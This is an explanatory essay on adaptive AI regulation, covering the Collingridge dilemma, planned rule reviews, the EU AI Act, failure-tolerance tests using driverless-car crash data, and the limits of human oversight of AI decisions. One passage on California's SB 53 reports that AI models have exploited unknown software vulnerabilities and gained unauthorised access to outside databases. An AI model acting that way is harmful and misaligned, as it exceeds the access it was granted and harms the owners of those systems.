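# Adaptive AI governance: rules that tolerate imperfect systems and change as evidence grows

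## Why AI rules go out of date, and what adaptive governance means

Adaptive AI governance means writing each AI rule together with a plan for revising it as evidence arrives. Its supporters assume that AI systems will sometimes fail, and that nobody yet knows enough about their safety to write permanent rules. The legislature must therefore decide what the rule requires, who will collect evidence on how it works in practice, when someone must review that evidence, and who may then change the rule. American regulators of air pollution, aircraft and medicines have used versions of this approach for decades.

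Rules of every kind go out of date because they rest on what people knew when they wrote them, and some stay in force after that knowledge improves. For example, regulators once made manufacturers add extra metal to cast parts to allow for uncertainty about the casting process. Engineers now understand casting well, but these "casting factors" still apply. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University gave this example at a meeting of the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC). *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the IRGC conference report that includes it, starts from the "pacing problem", the difficulty of keeping regulation up to date with science and technology.

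Other rules go out of date because something new appears that they do not cover. In 2021, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, which sorted AI systems by the risks they pose. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Parliament and the member states' Council then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The draft needed this chapter before it bound anyone, since the Act was not published in the EU's Official Journal until July 2024.

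### Acting early and acting late

The underlying difficulty is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this is seldom the case. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to justify it. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those effects are now obvious, but change is hard because so many other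 things have come to depend on the car. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage rather little with the rest of his argument. Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, because forecasters can weigh risks only if they have some idea of what might happen and how likely it is, and with a new technology people often lack even that. He advised them to choose decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. For the same reason, he preferred many small installations to a few enormous ones, even if that meant losing economies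 of scale.

Croy raises a good objection to this. Making mistakes easier to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late are not the only options, since people can make reliable predictions about most technologies to some degree. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also doubt the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and they note that Collingridge was never very specific about what counts as "early" or "late".

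AI in 2026 seems to fit Croy's middle ground, because some of its dangers are on record and others remain guesses. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's law for the most capable AI models, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so fast. A government that responds early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, uses the same term and adds that evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess.

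Collingridge worried that technologies become hard to change. The evidence dilemma extends this concern to rules, as Singer and colleagues worry that a hasty law may be as difficult to remove as the technology it regulates. If so, Collingridge's advice applies to the law as well, and legislators who must act on thin evidence should write rules that are easy to correct. California's SB 53 goes some way towards this. It lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The hope is that the next law will rest on better information than was available for SB 53.

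### Planned adaptation

The most useful definition of a correctable rule comes from McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*. They reserve the term "planned adaptation" for policies that meet two conditions:

- The government has committed itself in advance to re-evaluate the existing policy from scratch.
- Somebody makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for use in that re-evaluation.

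The words "in advance" exclude the rule changes that governments often make after a visible disaster or a political defeat. Such changes may be wise, but events forced them. The second condition excludes reviews in which officials only reread the material they already had. New research won't necessarily make the answer clearer. IRGC observes that a targeted research effort may even increase uncertainty while giving regulators a more accurate picture of it.

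McCray and colleagues wanted to know how often American regulators had done this. Regulators should have been doing it constantly, because from 1978 onwards Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton each told federal agencies to review their existing rules. Only Bush's 1992 initiative, which gave agencies 90 days to review all their rules, left a public account of what the agencies did. An adviser on regulation from Bush's own party later found it difficult to name specific changes it had produced.

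The three researchers assembled 32 review initiatives, most of them in environmental protection, health and safety. They first asked whether each initiative had really happened and had involved substantive changes to existing rules. More than half failed this test. Six of those were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. They then compared the rest with their definition. A few cases showed what they called "changing without learning", in which officials had altered or dropped rules without any concerted attempt to find out what the rules had achieved or cost. Several others showed "learning without changing". The federal highway safety agency, for example, had an active programme that studied the effects of its past rules and published a series of reports, but the staff the researchers interviewed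 knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust a rule.

The five initiatives that qualified were the Environmental Protection Agency's five-yearly reviews of air-quality standards, the system for aircraft safety, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, and two programmes that update nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals. The aircraft case shows that a government can plan for adaptation without a fixed schedule, by setting up the capacity to investigate in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to examine every civil aviation accident and sends recommendations to the authorities that can act on them. By one official count, those authorities had carried out more than 80 per cent of the recommendations. The medicines programme was a weak example because it relied on busy doctors to suspect a drug they had prescribed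 and report it.

The researchers gathered their cases informally, by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, and called the survey preliminary, so five out of 32 can't be read as a success rate. The survey also covers only one country and is sixteen years old. Still, the gap it found between promised and actual reviews is so wide that a better sample would probably still show one.

Two features of the five cases bear on AI. In all five, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule, so the people who would have to defend the old rule do not also judge the science. The prospect of a review also creates demand for research. McCray and colleagues argue that if everyone regards a rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for studies of whether it works. On that argument, the two conditions depend on each other, because a commitment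 to reconsider a rule prompts the research that gives reviewers something to reconsider. Agencies did not rush to adopt the idea, and in the cases the researchers examined, the pressure came from outside, usually from Congress.

### Where the words of a rule stand

How quickly an outdated rule can be changed depends on which layer of the law contains it. The top layer is the statute, which only a legislature can change, and the AI Act took three years from proposal to publication. Below that, a legislature can let an executive body alter chosen parts. In the EU, the Commission can do this by delegated act, for example to change an item on a list, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. In the United States, an agency writes rules under a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, which often takes a year or more. The next layer is technical standards,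 which committees of specialists draft. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Guidance is the quickest to change because the body that issued it can rewrite it alone, but it can only explain duties, not add to them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists guidelines on the practices that the Act prohibits, but the EU had to amend the statute to ban a further practice, the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent.

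Standards don't always change faster than legislation, and the AI Act is already an exception. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. By then the EU had proposed and passed an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in less than a year. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). European Parliament Research gives the missing standards as one of the reasons for the amendment.

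### One rule for a medical chatbot, written four ways

An invented rule helps show what adaptive governance is and what people mistake for it. Suppose a country allows chatbots to tell patients how urgent their symptoms are. The health regulator requires each chatbot to recognise at least 95% of emergencies in a test on written cases.

To make this rule adaptive, the regulator adds a plan for reviewing it. Operators must hand over a random sample of real conversations, with the patients' permission, and researchers compare each one with what the hospital later found. After 18 months an independent panel reports on the results. The regulator then has three months to keep, tighten or loosen the rule and publish its reasons. Suppose the sample holds 10,000 conversations, 200 of the patients had an emergency, and the chatbot missed 24 of them. It caught 88 per cent of the emergencies, although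 it had passed the written test with 96 per cent. The panel learns that the written cases are easier than real ones, which debating the 95 per cent pass mark would not have revealed. The sensible revision is a harder test with the same pass mark.

A government that favours light regulation might have set the bar at 80, or set no bar. That choice determines how much is demanded of companies. Adaptiveness concerns whether and how the demand changes later, so a strict rule may come with a review plan and a lenient one may go unchanged for thirty years. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), which proposes monitoring, evaluation, revision procedures and automatic reassessment for AI policy, describes the approach as "not a concession to regulatory weakness". The American air-quality reviews support this, since they have led to both tighter and looser limits. Suspicion is still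 reasonable, because a company that dislikes a rule has an incentive to call its removal "adaptive". The test is whether the plan allows the rule to become stricter and whether anyone is gathering the evidence that would show it should.

Under a voluntary commitment, the chatbot's makers would promise to reach 95 and to publish their results. They might learn a lot and improve faster than a regulator could require. But nobody could make them hand over the conversations if the results became embarrassing, and they could withdraw the promise in a bad year. Voluntary instruments can still support a binding rule. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps companies meet the AI Act's transparency requirements, which apply whether or not a company signs.

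Frequent amendment without a plan is the hardest case to tell apart from adaptation, because the rules change in both. Suppose the legislature writes the 95 per cent figure into a statute. A chatbot misses a heart attack, newspapers report it, and the legislature raises the figure to 99. The makers respond by having their chatbots send everyone with heartburn to hospital, emergency departments complain, and the legislature lowers the figure to 90. The rule has had three versions in two years, but nobody has counted the missed emergencies or the needless visits, so the legislature has learned nothing from the changes.

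The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk systems inside regulated products got an extra year, until August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mostly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much and that the amendment left those demands in place. Someone who supports the demands could still object that legislators postponed them because standards weren't ready, not because of evidence about how well the duties work. The high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone, so nobody knew from experience whether they protect people or what they cost, and a later start date does not by itself provide that experience.

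### What the approach takes for granted

Adaptive governance makes two assumptions, both present in Collingridge's definition of a decision that is easy to correct. One is reflected in his requirement that a mistake do only small damage. A regime that learns from failures has to let some happen, so it assumes that some level of failure is acceptable in the meantime. For the chatbot, this assumption is uncomfortable but arguable. The 24 missed emergencies are grave for the 24 patients, but whether a regulator may tolerate them depends partly on how many a nurse on a telephone line would have missed. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, revising the rule afterwards would not repair the damage.

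He also required that people discover the mistake quickly. Adaptive governance therefore assumes that evidence will arrive in time to be useful. The chatbot's regulator waits 18 months for the panel's report and up to three more for a decision. If the maker replaces the underlying model every six months, the panel's findings will describe a system that patients no longer use, and the regulator will have to judge how much of them still applies to the new one.

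## How much failure a rule should tolerate

A regulator who allows the use of a fallible system has to decide how much failure is too much. The four common tests for this can give different results for the same system.

Suppose a company runs 2,000 driverless taxis in one city. In a year they drive 100 million miles and have 120 crashes that injure somebody, or 1.2 per million miles. In one of those crashes, a taxi ran a red light. The city's average driver has 3 injury crashes per million miles, and its careful, sober drivers have 1. The company's engineers know of a sensor that would prevent 20 of the 120 crashes and cost $500 per taxi per year.

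| Test | How the regulator might apply it | Result for the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| No failures of a given kind | No taxi may run a red light | Fail: one did |
| No worse than a comparator | No more injury crashes per mile than the city's average driver | Pass: 1.2 per million miles against 3 |
| Below a fixed risk limit | At most 1.5 injury crashes per million miles | Pass: 1.2 |
| Risk reduced as far as is reasonably practicable | The company must adopt every safety measure whose cost is not out of proportion to the harm it prevents | Fail: the sensor would cost $50,000 per crash prevented, and the company has not fitted it |

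Some of these results could change even if the taxis didn't. If the regulator had chosen careful, sober drivers as the comparator, the fleet would have failed. If the sensor cost $50,000 per taxi, each prevented crash would cost $5 million, and the company could reasonably decline to fit it. The fixed limit stays at 1.5 until somebody rewrites it, even if better technology has made 0.5 easy to achieve, so it can go out of date as the old rules on cast metal did. The practicability test doesn't need rewriting, because each cheap new safety measure becomes compulsory. But it sets no maximum risk, so a company that has done everything practicable passes even if its cars are still more dangerous than human drivers.

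A ban on one kind of failure works best when the failure is narrow and the company can avoid it. A regulator can learn little about the other 119 crashes from a single red light run in 100 million miles. Countries also favour different tests. According to the Department of Infrastructure, Australia's planned driverless-car law will make a certified corporation responsible for each system's safety. The National Transport Commission, in *Keeping the Automated Driving System safe when it is on-road*, refers to that corporation taking "all reasonably practicable measures". Britain has chosen to judge systems against a benchmark.

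### The case for accepting imperfect systems

The argument for letting the taxis operate despite their 120 crashes has four premises:

1. No system is perfect.
2. The people who would otherwise do the job also fail.
3. People can see the system's failures and undo them.
4. Using the system produces learning that reduces its failures.

Hardly anyone disputes that no system is perfect, and this is a good reason not to demand zero crashes. The British Department for Transport's consultation on driverless cars, *Automated Vehicles* (2026), calls zero collisions unrealistic because the cars will behave differently from human drivers and may bring new risks. But the same premise could excuse almost anything. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe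 in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. "No system is perfect" is as true of Autoware as of the best robotaxi, so a regulator needs one of the other tests to decide how many crashes to allow.

People fail at driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with no improvement since 2014. According to the Department for Transport, human error contributed to 88 per cent of the collisions recorded in Britain in 2020. These figures don't show that a machine would fail less often. Showing that requires crash records and a decision about which humans to compare the machine with.

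### Crash records against human drivers

The best records concern Waymo, the American robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government until it raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, whereas human drivers left many crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

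Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which covers over five times as many miles.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 |
| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin | The same four areas and Atlanta |
| Comparator | All human drivers in the same urban areas | All human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most |
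| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | 1.28 against 4.06 (68% lower) | Not in its headline figures |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 against 1.49 (81% lower) | 0.67 against 3.77 (82% lower) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death, per million miles | Not calculated | 0.01 against 0.21 (95% lower) |

Both comparisons leave out freeways, and both depend on mileage that Waymo reports. The near-identical reductions in injury crashes are reassuring, but they rest on very different estimates of how often human drivers crash. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. The IIHS researchers did neither, and used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers under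 both methods, by 90 per cent and 76 per cent. A company with a narrower lead could pass or fail depending on who calculated the human rate.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes the IIHS team counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 per cent, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard.

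Neither comparison shows whether the cars kill fewer people. The IIHS team found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. But the human rate in its data is only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had none.

The results also cover only one company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the others' crash rates. Tesla has published figures for a system that a person must supervise. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), cars using it went about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with 0.7 million for an American benchmark. These figures measure the car and its supervisor together, so they don't show how the car would do alone.

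### Britain's careful and competent driver

The human drivers in both Waymo comparisons include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than this group's doesn't make a driverless fleet "safe". Britain has written a stricter benchmark into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The section is not yet in force, and the government says it aims to have the detailed rules ready by the second half of 2027.

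When the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland studied the question before the Act, they considered three comparators:

- a competent and careful driver;
- a driver who never causes an accident through his or her own fault;
- the average driver.

Everyone consulted wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on nothing beyond that. The Department for Transport now proposes to set the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, and no higher. It argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that could prevent crashes. A draft UN regulation also uses a careful and competent human driver as its benchmark.

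The Department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets are too small to produce enough data, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and the collisions would happen only after the minister had authorised the car. The Department's draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about good driving, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Department thinks cars that drive this way will be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That assumption is plausible, but a car might drive well in every situation the examiners thought of and still crash in one they missed. The Act's annual monitoring could reveal such failures, but only once the fleet is large enough for a pattern to show.

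Nobody has yet published a crash rate that directly answers the British question. In other safety research, Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it says it can't turn this comparison into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the average driver. To match them, careful drivers would also need to have 82 per cent fewer than average, which they may, but nobody has measured it.

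### Seeing failures and undoing them

The premise that people can see failures and undo them is too strong, because no one can undo a pedestrian's death. People can, however, undo the deployment. The robotaxi company Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Stopping did nothing for the victim, but it prevented a repetition. A more modest premise is that people can notice a failure soon enough to stop it from happening repeatedly.

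Even this depends on someone collecting the evidence, and the American system for doing so is weak. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description and all of some. The team had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents before it could start reading, and it calls the method unsustainable as fleets grow. If a smaller company's cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the federal data might not show it for a long time.

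### Learning by use, and the RAND model

The best-known study of the premise about learning is *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It compares a policy that lets people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Its model calculates road deaths year by year with and without driverless cars, using assumptions the user supplies, such as how quickly the cars spread and improve. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never saved more lives in the long run.

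RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and do 80 per cent of all driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, take only 30 years to reach the same share of driving and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

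A simplified calculation shows why starting early saves more lives. Suppose 40,000 people would otherwise die on the roads each year. If driverless cars do 5 per cent of the driving and are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they save 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 200 lives a year. If they do 80 per cent of the driving and are 90 per cent safer, they save 40,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 28,800. Nearly all the benefit comes later, when the cars are both common and much safer, so the better policy reaches that point sooner, even if its first cars are only slightly safer than human drivers.

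The same calculation shows how the argument could fail. If an early crash turned the public against driverless cars and delayed that later stage by one year, the delay would cancel 144 years of savings at the early rate. Kalra recognised the danger and thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, Cruise's and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down those companies' programmes. But the industry survived both, and Waymo kept expanding.

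RAND's documentation says the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. It calculates outcomes from the user's guesses, so agreement among 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems if they all share a doubtful assumption. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

The assumption that cars need wide use to become much safer now looks the most doubtful. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do about as well as early deployment if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they called implausible. Yet Waymo's cars already have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, after 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo learned from a small fleet on public roads in a few cities, an approach that falls between the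 two policies RAND compared.

How much of Waymo's safety came from that use is less clear. In the IIHS data, its rate of police-reportable crashes per million miles fell between 2023 and 2024, from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco. This is consistent with learning by use, but the rates are based on a few dozen crashes. Waymo's own figures combine all its software versions, so they can't show how much of the safety came from use.

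### Fewer errors that fall on different people

Suppose the invented taxis hit 12 wheelchair users in their year of driving because their training data contained few wheelchairs, and human drivers would have hit 4 over the same distance. Injury crashes overall have fallen from 300 to 120, but wheelchair users face three times the danger. The premise that the human alternative also fails holds for the city as a whole, but it does not hold for wheelchair users, who were safer with human drivers.

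The obvious fix is to apply the comparator to each group separately. Britain's draft principles move toward this by stating that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". But "disproportionate" is open to argument, since someone could defend 8 more injured wheelchair users by pointing to 180 fewer crashes. Small groups also have few crashes, so evidence about them takes the longest to accumulate.

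A change in the mix of crashes does not by itself mean that anyone is worse off. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when one type of crash falls faster than the total, other types make up a larger share of the crashes that remain. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of injury crashes, against about a sixth for human drivers, even though the rate of these collisions has fallen by 48 per cent.

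The evidence on cyclists is less consistent. The IIHS team counted three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists, when two or three would be expected at the human rate. Waymo's later figures show 9 cyclist crashes with injuries, when 65 would be expected with human drivers. The later figures deserve more weight because the numbers are larger, but it would be better if someone outside the company had checked them.

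### One flaw repeated across millions of users

Suppose 10,000 pharmacists look after 1,000 patients each, and each pharmacist has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a new guideline on doses. About 100 of them will misread it, and about 100,000 patients will get the wrong dose. Now suppose one AI model advises all 10 million patients and has the same 1 per cent chance of misreading the guideline. The expected number of wrong doses is still 100,000, but the model will give the wrong dose either to nobody or to all 10 million patients. A test that compares averages would not detect this difference.

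This breaks the premise that people can see failures and undo them, because the harm may be done before anyone notices. A pharmacist's mistake stands out when 9,900 colleagues give a different dose, but if every patient gets the same wrong dose, there is no correct one to compare it with. A good track record is also weaker evidence of safety than usual, since a model with a hidden flaw may look perfect until a situation exposes it.

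However, one correction fixes the model for everybody, whereas someone would have to find and retrain 100 pharmacists one by one. How much harm a flaw in the model does therefore depends on how quickly people find it. Driverless fleets have the same strength and weakness because their cars share software. Waymo says it assesses each new release before putting it on the road. This is necessary because millions of safe miles with older versions don't guarantee that the next one will be safe.

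### Harm that cannot be undone

Harm is reversible when people can restore the victim to roughly their earlier position without too much expense or effort. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can usually reconsider and pay compensation. Nobody can reverse a death, yet societies accept some risk of death on the roads, partly because each crash does limited harm and regulators can still change the rules afterwards. The argument for accepting imperfection no longer holds when a failure would leave regulators unable to do so.

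Suppose a developer publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers needed to run it, and thousands of people download them. If the model later proves able to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the developer can't recall the copies. People would learn from the failure too late to apply the lesson to that model.

The value of waiting in such a case can be large. Suppose publishing brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, with a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and causes a loss of 5,000 instead. Publishing now is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49 on average, so a simple comparison of benefits and losses would favour it. But if a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.99 × 90, or about 89. If the developer could instead withdraw the model as soon as harm appeared and keep the loss to 100, publishing now would be worth 98, which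 is more than waiting.

This assumes that the year of testing would reveal the danger. Kalra and Groves assumed the opposite about cars, which they expected to improve slowly while off the road. If testing could reveal nothing about the model either, a year's delay would only lose a year's benefits, and the regulator would have to choose between publishing at an average value of 49 and never publishing. A fixed limit on the chance of such a loss, for example one in 10,000, would forbid publication. A comparator would help little, since no human doing the same job could cause a loss that large.

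## Human judgement as a safeguard

Many laws permit a fallible AI system on condition that a person oversees it, meaning that someone can check, correct or stop it. That person may have any of four jobs. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit:

- A caseworker approves or changes each decision before the claimant hears of it.
- A supervisor watches how the system is running and can switch it off, but doesn't read individual claims.
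- An appeals officer reconsiders a decision after the claimant complains.
- The city council decides whether the office should use the system at all.

These jobs protect against different failures. The caseworker may save a family from a wrong refusal, but she sees one claim at a time, so she is badly placed to notice that the system refuses too many. Hundreds of American hospitals had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, recounts that the hospitals were using the model before anyone independent had evaluated it. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Someone in the supervisor's position could have discovered this with the right data, but no doctor could have worked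 it out from one patient's alert.

Appeals help only the people who make them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that twelve of the laws let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Colorado's new AI law also includes a right to human review. Green objects that many people lack the means or knowledge to use such a right, and that the harm has already happened by the time they do. If a system works as intended but the office shouldn't be using it, only the council can deal with it.

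### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The developer must either build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

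- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the facts should overrule it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation;
- stop the system with a button or something similar.

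When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

These provisions cover the caseworker's and the supervisor's jobs. They don't create an appeal, and the power not to use the system applies only to particular situations, so it doesn't extend to the council's decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and oversight, points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but doesn't require that person to be present.

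Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications. Developers need only help overseers "remain aware" of the bias, which may not be enough. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Sánchez describes a more recent trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received deliberately wrong AI suggestions in half its cases and reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained physicians, so the course may still have helped somewhat. But a developer could arguably satisfy this part of Article 14 with training and an on-screen warning, and the caseworkers might still approve wrong decisions.

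### When review adds errors

Suppose the welfare system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. The caseworker corrects 30 per cent of the errors, which is 60, so 140 remain. She also overturns 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 98 new errors. After her review, 238 decisions are wrong, 38 more than without it.

She isn't careless. She is 30 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. But there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so she would have to be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong one before her review reduced the total. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions the system gets wrong, review reduces errors only when

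share of errors corrected ÷ share of right decisions overturned > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

The caseworker could pass this test by catching more than 49 per cent of the errors, or by overturning fewer than about 0.6 per cent of the right decisions. She could also pass it without changing at all, if the system were worse:

| Wrong before review, of 10,000 | Errors she corrects (30%) | Right decisions she overturns (1%) | Wrong after review |
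|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |
| 323 | 97 | 97 | 323 |
| 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |

A reviewer who was useful when the office bought the system can therefore become harmful as the developer improves it. A law that requires her approval for every decision would keep her in that role even then.

The office might do better by giving her fewer claims to review. Suppose it can pick out 1,000 doubtful claims that include 150 of the 200 errors. She corrects 45 of those errors and overturns 8 or 9 of the 850 right decisions. Her review now reduces the total errors from 200 to about 164, and it takes a tenth of the time.

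The calculation also counts all errors equally. If her 60 corrections prevent evictions and her 98 mistakes are small overpayments, the review may be worth having even though it increases the number of errors. A legislature that wants review for this reason should say which errors it cares about, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewer is preventing them.

### How well people catch AI errors

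Whether people working with AI perform better in experiments depends on what they are compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) below the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

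Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI when they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the results varied widely and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human checks.

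Supporters of oversight can cite the 0.53 figure and critics the 0.35 figure. The case for a law that requires a person to approve an AI's decisions in order to catch its errors depends on how the person and the AI together compare with the AI alone, and together they usually do worse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both results in the same group of skin specialists. The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. But the published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. As reviewers of the AI, the physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors, about a third, and ended with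 a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, about a tenth. They caught errors about as often as the invented caseworker but overturned right answers ten times as often.

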